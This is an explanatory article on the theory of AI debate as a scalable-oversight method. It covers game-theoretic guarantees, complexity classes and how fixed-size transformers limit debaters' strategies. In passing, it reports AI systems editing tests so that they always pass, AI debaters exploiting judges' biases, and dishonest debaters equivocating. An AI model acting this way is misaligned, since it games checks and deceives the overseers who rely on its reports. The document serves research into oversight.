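# Modelling AI debaters as neural networks of bounded size: what can be proved about debate

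## AI debate and the terms its theory uses

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even check, unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge decides who argued better, and both systems learn from a reward based on that verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. Computer scientists have since treated such debates as mathematical games and tried to prove that a debater who defends the truth can win them. Their proofs use game theory and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem takes.

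### Why training needs a verdict

Much of modern AI training works by reward. A system produces an answer, some procedure scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program can score some answers, such as numerical answers in mathematics or code that comes with a test suite, and this takes few resources and is fairly dependable. Other answers need a human judge, which works only if the person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

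Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent carrying out a whole research project in quantitative social science, a case where a person probably cannot judge the work reliably. Such a project contains many decisions with more than one defensible choice, plus rules that nobody thought to write into the task, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. An expert who reads the finished paper could easily miss a breach of such a rule. Mistaken rewards also do damage. Li and colleagues note that AI systems often find ways to cheat in slightly misconfigured programming tasks, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass, and that in some cases the dishonesty has carried over to tasks unrelated to code.

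Debate adds a second AI system, which is rewarded for exposing flaws in the first one's answer. The judge then only has to recognise a flaw that has been pointed out, rather than find it. Debate depends on the hypothesis, stated by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others.

### A pull request, argued down to a version number

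A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program's source code, and a long one is hard to review. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pull request to show how a debate moves from a large claim to a small one. Here, Alice is the AI system that wrote the code and Bob is the one that reviews it.

Alice claims that her code is correct. Bob replies that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input and maintains that it returns the right value. Bob then picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function (ready-made code that Alice's program relies on), and says that the library function does not behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the production environment runs a version of the library that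 differs from the documentation. The judge can now look up the version without having to read Alice's code.

The version number settles only the objection on which Bob chose to stake the debate, and does not prove a large body of code right. If Bob is a strong reviewer and even that objection fails, the judge has some reason to think he had no better one. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible arguments and counterarguments about a question as a huge tree, and a debate as a single path through it. The path is evidence about the tree only if both sides choose their moves well. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur can watch two professionals play once and make a fair guess at who is stronger, without being able to evaluate a single move.

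The judge also has to hear the whole debate before ruling. In another of their examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge would pick Bali after the second statement, Alaska after the third, and Bali again after the fourth.

### The debate game and its judge

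Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a *debate protocol* as a set of strategies open to Alice, a set open to Bob, and a verifier, which is the procedure that turns a finished debate into a score. A *strategy* is a function that takes the question and everything both sides have said so far and returns the next message. A language model that can argue well about any pull request computes a strategy, but a single good argument about one pull request is not a strategy.

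The game starts with a question x, drawn at random from some distribution. Alice answers yes or no, and she and Bob exchange messages. The verifier then reads the transcript, consults the human judge where needed, and outputs a number V between −1 and 1. Alice's *payoff* is V and Bob's is −V. Because one player's gain is always the other's loss, the game is *zero-sum*. If V can only be 1 or −1 and Alice wins three quarters of her debates, her average payoff is 0.5.

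Debate theory models the human judge as an *oracle*, which in complexity theory is a device that answers any question of a fixed form in a single step. Calling it a *black box* means that an algorithm can ask it questions but can't examine how it produces the answers. The human-judgement oracle answers small yes-or-no questions, such as whether the library version matches the documentation. Theorists count how many questions a protocol needs because each one represents some of a person's time.

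Proofs that assume an infallible oracle describe a better judge than any available one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes how advanced AI systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases, which is called judge hacking. Plain mistakes by the judge can also do harm. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who do not know the judge's standards and have to learn them from the verdicts. For every constant d above 1, they found problems on which the best non-random learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is faultless, but k corrupted verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows like d times k.

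### Completeness and soundness

Debate theorists try to prove two guarantees about a protocol. *Completeness* means that a debater who defends a true answer can win, or can earn at least a stated payoff, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that when a debater defends a false answer, the opponent can win, or can hold the debater below a stated payoff. A useful protocol needs both, because a verifier that always rules for the debater defending the answer is complete and one that always rules for the opponent is sound, but neither one's verdict depends on whether the answer is true.

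Theorems about what Bob "can" do differ in strength. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob has one honest strategy that beats every dishonest Alice with overwhelming probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the weaker result that for each Alice there is some Bob who limits her payoff, on average over the questions, and a different Alice may require a different Bob. Neither result guarantees that training will produce such a Bob. Lechner and colleagues criticise most of the existing theory for studying debaters who already know how the judge decides and leaving out how they would learn to play.

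### Dominant strategies and equilibria

Game theorists have names for these promises. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates three of them with one small game, shown below. Alice picks the row and Bob picks the column. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Alice: Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

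A *dominant strategy* is one that is best whatever the opponent does. Up is dominant for Alice, since it earns her 1 rather than 0 against Left and 3 rather than 2 against Right. Bob has no dominant strategy, because he prefers Left against Up and Right against Down.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only one here is Up and Left, where each player gets 1.

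In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the follower sees the commitment and responds as well as possible. If Alice can bind herself to Down, Bob's best reply is Right, and she earns 2 instead of 1. Announcing Down without being bound to it would not work, because she would then want to switch back to Up and Bob would expect that. She does even better by committing to a *mixed strategy*, a random choice with fixed odds. If she plays Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, Bob still prefers Right, and Alice averages 2.49.

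Debate is a zero-sum game, unlike Conitzer's example. In a zero-sum game the leader gains nothing by going first, because whatever the follower gains from seeing her choice, she loses. In matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Bob wins 1 from Alice if the coins match, and Alice wins 1 from Bob if they differ. If Alice commits to heads, Bob shows heads and wins every time. If she commits to a fair coin toss, Bob can only break even. More generally, when both players can use any mixed strategy, the leader's best commitment in a zero-sum game is her Nash equilibrium strategy, as Conitzer explains using John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Without mixed strategies this equivalence can fail, as it does in matching pennies.

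For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads, because their proof builds Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which requires Alice's strategy to be fixed first. Li and colleagues designed their protocol so that honest play is dominant for both debaters. They argue that in practice training reaches dominant strategies much more stably than Stackelberg equilibria.

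### Measuring what a debater can compute

An *algorithm* is a finite list of exact instructions, and its *running time* is the number of elementary steps it takes, as a function of the length n of its input. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds the number of steps. They usually contrast this with exponential time, such as 2ⁿ. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. This definition of efficiency is rough. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but would be useless.

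The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, which is polynomial time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the reverse problem of finding a product's prime factors. Testing whether a number is prime is much easier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* credits Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena with a polynomial-time test in 2004. A computer can therefore establish that a number is not prime without finding any of its prime factors.

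Three classes of yes-or-no problems come up constantly in debate theory:

- **P** contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm can answer.
- **NP** contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, even if finding the proof is hard. Sudoku is the familiar case: filling in a large grid may take very long, and checking a filled one is quick.
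- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is an example.

Irving and colleagues treat complexity classes as levels of supervision. A judge who can work out the answers corresponds to P, and a judge who can check an answer they are shown corresponds to NP. Their main theorem shows that debate between perfect players corresponds to PSPACE.

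A *circuit* is a fixed wiring of simple gates, each of which combines a few bits into one, and its *size* is the number of gates. A circuit has a set number of input wires, so longer inputs need a new circuit, whereas an algorithm accepts inputs of any length. A trained neural network has a fixed number of parts, so in this respect it is more like a circuit than an algorithm. Circuits can also include gates that consult an oracle. In prover-estimator debate, a gate in Bob's circuit may run one of Alice's strategies, so the circuit's size measures his computation relative to hers.

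### The same game with fewer strategies

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) analyses a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob wins if he can factor it. In conventional game theory Bob always wins, because every number has a prime factorisation and his strategy can be the function that takes each number to its factors. In practice Alice would probably win, because she can quickly multiply two long random primes and Bob could not factor the product in a reasonable time. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) traces this kind of mismatch to the assumption that computation uses none of the players' time or other resources.

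The rules of the game and the payoffs can stay exactly as they are while the winner changes:

| Numbers Alice may send | Strategies Bob may use | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| any | every function | Bob |
| any | polynomial-time algorithms | Alice, if factoring is hard on average |
| at most six digits | polynomial-time algorithms | Bob |

Alice wins if only Bob's set is made smaller, but Bob wins again if Alice's set is made smaller too. Alice's win in the middle row depends on her choosing a new number for each game. If the number were known in advance, Bob could win with a very short program that already contained its factors.

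A strict time limit is a crude way to restrict what players can compute. Fortnow and Santhanam object that a player who needs 101 seconds should not lose everything because the limit was 100, so they reduce the payoffs with every step of computation instead. Either way, we can't determine who wins until we specify what the players can compute.

A theorem that the honest debater can win is also incomplete unless it specifies the set of strategies available to each side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention one natural choice, the language models of a given architecture and size. The question is which guarantees hold for debaters from that set, and which require Alice or Bob to use a strategy that no such model could carry out.

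## How a language model of fixed size becomes a set of strategies

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities also depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody knows in advance which weights training will end with, so a theorem about debate training has to cover the set of functions that the possible weights produce.

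### The formal definition

For every whole number n, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take two finite sets of functions, Aₙ for Alice and Bₙ for Bob. Each function's input and output are strings of O(n) bits, meaning at most some constant times n. They use the same verifier V for every n, and it must run in polynomial time.

Alice and Bob each choose one function before the game draws a question of n bits, so they can't switch functions between questions or during a debate. The question and the transcript together must fit in O(n) bits.

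Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that these sets could be the language models of a given architecture and size. V could then be the prompts and scaffolding of the debate. The *architecture* is the plan of the network, including the number of layers and their width. *Scaffolding* is the ordinary software around a model, which determines what text the model receives and acts on its output. The suggestion is one sentence in their paper, and turning it into an actual set of functions requires several more decisions.

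### Counting the networks

A network with N weights of b bits each has 2ᵇᴺ possible settings. Different settings may compute the same function, so the set A of strategies contains at most 2ᵇᴺ members, and its base-2 logarithm, log|A|, is at most bN. For 8 billion weights of 16 bits, bN is 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, or 16 gigabytes.

The set of *all* functions from m-bit strings to m-bit strings is finite too, so knowing that the set of networks is finite does not rule out any function. The base-2 logarithm of the number of functions is m·2ᵐ, which is astronomically large even for a short paragraph of text. The set of networks is far smaller. Specifying a yes-or-no function of a 37-bit question takes one bit for each of the 2³⁷ possible questions, or about 1.37 × 10¹¹ bits. The weights of an 8-billion-weight network hold 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so networks of this size can compute only a tiny fraction of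 such functions, even though 37 bits is less than five characters of plain text.

A finite set of strategies guarantees that best replies exist. For each Alice, some Bob does best against her, and some Alice does best when Bob always replies that way. In an infinite set, payoffs can approach a limit that no strategy reaches. Finiteness also lets a theorist draw conclusions about every strategy at once from a limited number of debates, and the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies.

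Suppose Bob's strategy is fixed and we estimate the average payoff of one strategy of Alice's by running m debates on random questions. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·e^(−mε²/2). To have good estimates for all of Alice's strategies at once, we add up these failure probabilities, which multiplies the bound by |A|. The total stays below δ if

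m ≥ (2/ε²) · (ln|A| + ln(2/δ)).

With an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, about 1,060 debates are enough for a single strategy, and about 1.8 × 10¹³ are enough for the whole 8-billion-weight set. The second number may be far more than necessary, but any guarantee for the whole set that rests on this argument requires that many debates, and each debate may require a human judgement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a key step of their proof so that Bob's computation in that step does not depend on |A|. Bob assigns probabilities to all 2^q combinations of answers to q subclaims, and his computation grows with the square of 2^q. An earlier method, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2022, requires computation proportional to 2^q times log|A|. For three subclaims, ignoring constants, the factors are about 10¹² for the old method and 64 for the new one. The old method would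 need less computation only above about 37 subclaims.

### Turning probabilities into messages

The weights alone do not determine a strategy. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) describes a working language model as three parts: the network, a *decoding rule* that chooses a token using the network's probabilities, and a *context manager* that selects which tokens the network receives at each step.

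The formal definition requires each strategy to be a function, so the decoding rule must always give the same output for the same input. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, point out that the network's computation is deterministic, but that its output can be random because practical systems often sample the next token at random. One remedy is to always take the most probable token. Another is to fix the seed of the random number generator and count it as part of the strategy, which adds only the seed's few bits to log|A|.

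Fixing the seed is a disadvantage in games where a player needs to be unpredictable. If Alice plays matching pennies with a known seed, she is as predictable as if she always showed heads, and in a Stackelberg equilibrium Bob replies to her exact function. The alternative is to treat a model that samples as a random mixture of deterministic strategies, and then to study equilibria among mixtures of networks. Prover-estimator debate reduces the need for the players to randomize, because Bob states probabilities and the verifier makes the random draws.

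### Context windows and scaffolding

The number of weights also does not determine how much text a model can take in. Real models have a *context window* of fixed length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. If a debate is longer than the window, the context manager has to drop or compress some of it, and Cui and colleagues proved that how it does this can matter more than the network.

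Some coding tools have the model summarize the text so far when the context window is nearly full, and continue from the summary. The system's whole memory then always fits in one window. A window can be filled in only finitely many ways, so the system is a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. Such a machine cannot check whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical, or whether a binary addition of arbitrary length is correct. A debater with this kind of memory could not compare two versions of an arbitrarily long program exactly.

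A different manager keeps the entire text in a queue. It shows the network the front of the queue, adds the new token at the back and removes one from the front. This system is exactly as powerful as a computer whose memory is proportional to the length of the input. If the manager lets the network read and write an external memory, the system becomes *Turing-complete*, meaning it can carry out any computation that a computer program can.

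Lengthening the window is similar to adding memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete (2025)* proves that transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE if their weights have fixed precision and their window grows as a polynomial in the input length. The window has to grow with the memory a task needs, not with its running time, which may be exponential.

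Scaffolding can belong either to the rules or to the strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating it as part of V, so that it stays the same whatever strategies the debaters choose and falls under V's polynomial time limit. But if Bob is a code-reviewing agent that writes and runs its own tests, his strategy includes the programs he runs, and the number of weights no longer limits his computation. Cui and colleagues note that a system whose context manager can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever network it contains. To keep Bob within a bounded class, the theorist has to limit his calls and the running time of his tools as well as his weights.

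### One network for all lengths, or one for each

The formal definition doesn't require Aₙ and Aₙ₊₁ to be related, so Alice may use one network for 1,000-bit questions and an unrelated one for 1,001-bit questions. In practice, a company deploys the same model for questions of every length.

Complexity theory is of little use for analysing a single network with a fixed context window. The network can receive only finitely many inputs, so a huge table could list all its answers, and looking up an answer in a fixed table takes constant time. Saying that the network "runs in polynomial time" is therefore true but uninformative. It is informative only if the inputs can grow, and then something else must grow too, or the network will reach its limits.

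Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved such limits for one fixed transformer with inputs of any length, even if it can write out intermediate steps. If its arithmetic has finite precision, it cannot add up 1 + 1 + … + 1 correctly for every number of ones, because the signals that mark a token's position start to repeat and small numbers round to zero. Even with unlimited precision, changing one token before the last in an input of length n moves the output of a network with L layers by at most a constant times (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Changing one digit in a long enough input therefore hardly changes the network's output, even when it changes the answer to a sum. Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent made of finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools can carry out any computation.

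Complexity theorists call a model of computation *uniform* if one algorithm handles all input lengths, and *non-uniform* if each length may have its own circuit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives an earlier debate protocol in the uniform model. It defines Alice, Bob and the verifier as three programs with time limits, each of which works for every input length n. The 2026 protocol is non-uniform, with separate sets of strategies for each n.

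Non-uniform strategies can contain information that no program could compute. The class *P/poly* consists of the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. Suppose the question is a string of n ones, and the right answer is whether the nth program ever stops. No algorithm can answer this for all n, but a family of tiny circuits can, because the circuit for length n only needs to contain one bit, the correct answer. These circuits exist even though no algorithm can produce them all.

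Trained networks fall between these two models. They use the same weights for inputs of every length, but those weights can store the results of long computations and facts about the world that can't be computed from the question alone. A proof that some circuit wins for Bob therefore doesn't show how to find that circuit. In the prover-estimator proof, the procedure that constructs Bob's circuit needs the true answers, so nobody can run it on the questions debate is meant for.

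### What a transformer computes in one pass

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, the model computes a weighted average of information from other positions for every position in the text, an operation called *attention*, and then does a small calculation at each position. Information can therefore go through only as many rounds of processing as there are layers, and a longer text adds positions to each layer without adding more rounds.

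Theorists describe one pass of a language model using circuits of constant depth, whose gates may have any number of inputs. The class *AC⁰* contains the problems that such circuits can solve at polynomial size with AND, OR and NOT gates. *TC⁰* also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's summary of the results, one pass stays within AC⁰ if each number in the computation has a fixed number of bits, and within TC⁰ if the number of bits may grow like log n. The usual proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit and joins these circuits.

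The difference matters even for simple questions. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute the majority function, so a constant-precision transformer cannot tell in one pass, for lists of every length, whether most of the listed studies support a drug. TC⁰ circuits can compute majority with one gate. When Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026, no one had proved whether TC⁰ circuits can also solve every problem in P, though most theorists expect that they cannot.

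He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this limit with a task that seems to need sequential steps: multiplying a long sequence of elements from a group, which is a set with a multiplication rule in which the order of the factors can matter. One of their groups, A₅, has 60 possible results. If the standard conjecture about TC⁰ is true, no shallow circuit does better than guessing once the sequence is long enough. Small transformers that learned to write down each intermediate product solved the task at every length tested, up to 128 elements. When the experimenters erased those intermediate products, accuracy fell to chance.

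### Adding a chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the text that a model writes before its answer. The model reads each new token in the next pass, so a chain of t tokens allows t passes in a row. The table shows what these passes add for transformers whose precision grows like log n.

| Length of the chain | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| about log n tokens | still only problems in TC⁰ |
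| about n tokens | everything that finite-state machines can solve, and nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |
| unlimited | everything that a computer program can solve |

The third row comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, so a computation of t steps takes t tokens. Each token records the symbol that the machine wrote and the direction in which it moved. To work out which symbol the machine is reading now, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the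 machine was there, and copies the symbol it wrote there.

Merrill and Sabharwal used one set of weights for all input lengths. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that in the non-uniform model, where the weights can change with the input length, a chain of T tokens is enough to compute any circuit of size T. Chains of polynomial length can therefore solve every problem in P/poly, including the question about the nth program if the network already contains the right answers.

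These constructions use idealised parts. Merrill and Sabharwal's attention picks out exactly the best-matching positions, while real models use a smoother weighting called softmax. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, used softmax attention and rounded numbers, which is closer to real models. Their transformers also imitate Turing machines, but depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the number of weights with the cube of that logarithm. Going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies their bound on the number of weights by eight. By this account, a fixed architecture can run a chain of thought only up to some length, though that limit rises quickly with the size of the network.

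A chain of thought changes which strategies the models compute, but not the upper bound on their number. With a deterministic decoding rule and a fixed limit on tokens, each setting of the weights still computes one function, so log|A| is still at most 1.28 × 10¹¹ for the 8-billion-weight model. "Models of a given architecture and size" therefore describes a definite set of strategies only if we also specify how many tokens the debaters may write before each message.

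### Strategies that call other strategies

Proofs about debate often build a new strategy from existing ones. In prover-estimator debate, the honest Alice works out the true answer to each of q subclaims, compares these answers with Bob's probabilities, and pursues the subclaim where his probability is furthest from the true answer. If Aₙ contains a network that answers any one subclaim correctly, Alice's full strategy can call this network q times and then make the comparison. A set of strategies is *closed* under such combinations if it contains every strategy built from its members in this way.

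The set of networks up to a fixed size is generally not closed under combination. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, use the fact that two networks combine into one whose size is roughly the sum of theirs. If both are at the size limit, the combined network is roughly twice the allowed size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for any set of functions, but their proof assumes that Alice's combined strategy is in Aₙ, so the theorem needs a set that contains such combinations. This problem doesn't arise for Bob's set because they define it as circuits that can call Alice's strategies.

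A longer chain of thought can help Alice here. One network can use the same weights to answer the q subclaims in turn and then compare them, which takes roughly q times as many tokens. The network must still either have learned the whole procedure or get instructions for it from the scaffolding.

Larger classes allow some repeated calls. He and colleagues proved that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is still a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, even if the procedure uses randomness. So TC⁰ as a whole is closed under a constant number of calls, although the circuit's depth and size increase. This result does not cover polynomially many calls in a row, which would amount to a chain of thought of polynomial length and so give all of P. The class P itself is closed under polynomially many calls, provided their inputs stay polynomially long.

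Błasiok and colleagues showed how to do without closure at most network sizes. They consider networks that predict probabilities, and smaller "auditor" networks of k nodes that detect systematic errors in those predictions. When an auditor detects one, adding a correction of about k nodes lowers the predictor's squared error. The best predictor with n nodes might still contain such an error, because the corrected network would exceed n nodes. But the lowest achievable squared error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as n grows. An extra k nodes can therefore lower it by more than α for at most k/α values of n. At every other size, the auditors can detect almost no systematic error in the best predictor. The exact bound is (k + 2)/α exceptional sizes, which is 100,200 for k = 1,000 and α = 0.01. The argument applies to the best network of each size, which training may not find.

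### Language models as polynomial-time machines

Much of debate theory assumes that debaters run in polynomial time. This is a safe upper bound on what a dishonest language model can compute, because each forward pass takes polynomial time, and so do polynomially many passes. A guarantee against every polynomial-time opponent therefore covers language models with chains of thought of polynomial length, as long as their tools also run in polynomial time. If the network may differ from one input length to the next, the guarantee has to hold against circuits of polynomial size.

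It is riskier to assume that a language model can play any honest strategy that runs in polynomial time. Suppose a strategy takes n² steps on a question of n tokens, and the model writes one token per step. If the question and the chain of thought must share a window of 256,000 tokens, the question can be at most about 505 tokens long, roughly a page of text. Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is often impractical.

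Training may not find a strategy even if a network of the given size can represent it. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization (2026)* reports a theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that learn from short inputs and then have to handle longer ones. Under their model of learning, transformers can do this only for problems in TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. The extra power in the lower rows of the table comes from weights that can be constructed by hand, and by this result training on short debates would not reach it.

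Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a search algorithm that tries a digit and backtracks when it fails. With an ordinary chain of thought, the models failed once the text exceeded a certain length. Larger models handled longer texts, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Models of the same small size reliably solved very hard Sudokus when they could stop at intervals, summarise their progress and continue from the summary.

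## What can be proved for unlimited debaters, and what fails for limited ones

The strongest theorems about debate assume none of these limits on language models. In them, Alice and Bob may use any function as a strategy, even one that no computer could evaluate in the lifetime of the universe. Under this assumption, Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

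### Debate as alternating choices

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and all the messages and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and sends a single message x, and Bob doesn't reply. She can win exactly when some x makes H output 1, written ∃x H(q, x) = 1, where ∃ means "there exists". Problems of this form make up NP, with x as the proof.

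Suppose Bob then replies with a message y. Alice can be sure of winning only if some x wins against every possible reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∀ means "for all". Each further message adds another ∃ or ∀, alternating between the two. For any fixed number of messages, the formulas define one level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. If the number of messages can grow polynomially with the length of the question, they define PSPACE.

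The strategy class matters because of what these symbols mean. If the whole formula is true, Alice has a next message that keeps it true whatever Bob says. A rule that assigns such a message to every possible transcript is a function, so the class of all functions contains a winning strategy for her. By the same argument, if the formula is false, the class contains a winning strategy for Bob. The proof does not require that anyone can compute either function.

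### Checking a huge computation at one point

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The rules make her split her count, so she says five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob knows there are only four up to 10 and picks that half. Alice then says three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob picks 6 to 10. After two more rounds, Alice is claiming that 9 is prime, and the judge can check that 9 is 3 × 3. If Alice had said eight at the start and split it correctly, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

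The judge does a few additions and tests one number. There are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to 100 bits, but each round halves the range, so about 100 rounds are enough.

The same halving works for any computation in PSPACE. A program with s bits of memory can run for about 2ˢ steps before it has to repeat itself. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. If her final state is wrong, her account of at least one half of the run contains an error. Bob picks a half with an error, Alice states what the memory contains at its midpoint, and so on. After about s rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

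Debate of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE either, because a program can solve any such game by trying the possible transcripts one after another and backtracking, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in a footnote to *Writeup*. This may take exponential time, but the program only has to store one transcript at a time.

Complexity theorists knew all this long before anyone proposed debate for AI. Li and colleagues trace the idea to 1981 work by Chandra and colleagues on *alternating Turing machines*. These machines have two kinds of branching step. In one, the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and in the other, it accepts only if every branch does.

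The equivalence with PSPACE still holds if H can query the human-judgement oracle, because ∃ and ∀ range only over messages. This is a reason to use two debaters instead of one. A single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE, but the known proof turns the question into polynomials and evaluates them at points that don't correspond to any question a person could answer.

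Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They take it to show that, in principle, debate can be limited by the debaters' ability rather than by the judge's ability to supervise them.

### Cross-examination and NEXP

The halving argument requires Alice to state the computer's entire memory, so the memory has to fit into a transcript the judge can read. If it doesn't fit, she can only describe it loosely and can later change what she meant. Barnes and colleagues found this problem in debates between people about an iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air together in one step and the ice alone in another.

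Their remedy is *cross-examination*. Bob may question a copy of Alice that was saved when she made a statement, so the copy knows nothing of the later debate. If the computation's memory is too large to write down, he can ask the copy for any single bit of it at any step. Consistent answers commit Alice to a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes that record out. Bob can then steer the debate to a step where the record is wrong. If Alice gives a different value for a bit there, he shows the judge the copy's answer.

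With cross-examination, unlimited debaters can settle problems in *NEXP*, where a "yes" answer has a proof of up to exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. But Bob has to know where the error is in a record that may be longer than any computer could store. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a debater must be unpredictable to one copy of itself while agreeing with the others.

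### How much the judge has to read

A transcript of polynomial length can still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does. The measure doesn't count the transcript's length or the work of the debaters, whom the paper describes as "all-powerful".

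If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The proof is a simple form of cross-examination:

1. Alice, who argues for "no", writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or points out that the final gate says "yes". Naming a gate takes log₂ s bits.
3. The verifier reads those bits, Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks that one gate.

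If the right answer is "yes", Alice must either write "yes" at the final gate or get some gate wrong, so Bob can always name either the final gate or a wrong one. For a circuit of about a million gates, the verifier reads 23 bits.

The trick also works on the judge's computation. A polynomial-time judge in a PSPACE debate can be written as a circuit of polynomial size, so Alice can write out that circuit's gates and Bob can point to one of them. The logarithm of a polynomial in n is at most a constant times log n, so O(log n) bits are enough for every problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems for which O(log n) bits are enough are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of extra information for each input length.

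No verifier can do much better. A verifier that reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2ˡ positions it could ever look at. It therefore needs to read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the question. A verifier that makes random choices and may err a third of the time still needs log₂ n − 3. For a question of a million bits, the paper gives a lower bound of around 20 bits. If the judge's reasoning takes a circuit of 10¹² gates, the proof gives about 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

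These bits are not the same as human judgements, and the paper leaves open how many questions a person would have to answer in such a debate. It also leaves open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power. Where a small circuit for the problem exists, both debaters can play honestly by running it, so the bound of log₂ s + 3 would still hold under such a limit. The PSPACE result, however, starts from a debate between unlimited players, and its proof does not reduce the computing power they need.

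### Trained networks as imperfect players

Irving and colleagues knew that no practical system would play debate perfectly. They proposed to approximate perfect play through *self-play*, in which a network trains against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did to master Go. They hoped that debaters near an equilibrium would sometimes miss an argument but would not mislead the judge on purpose, though they called this "far from a solid argument".

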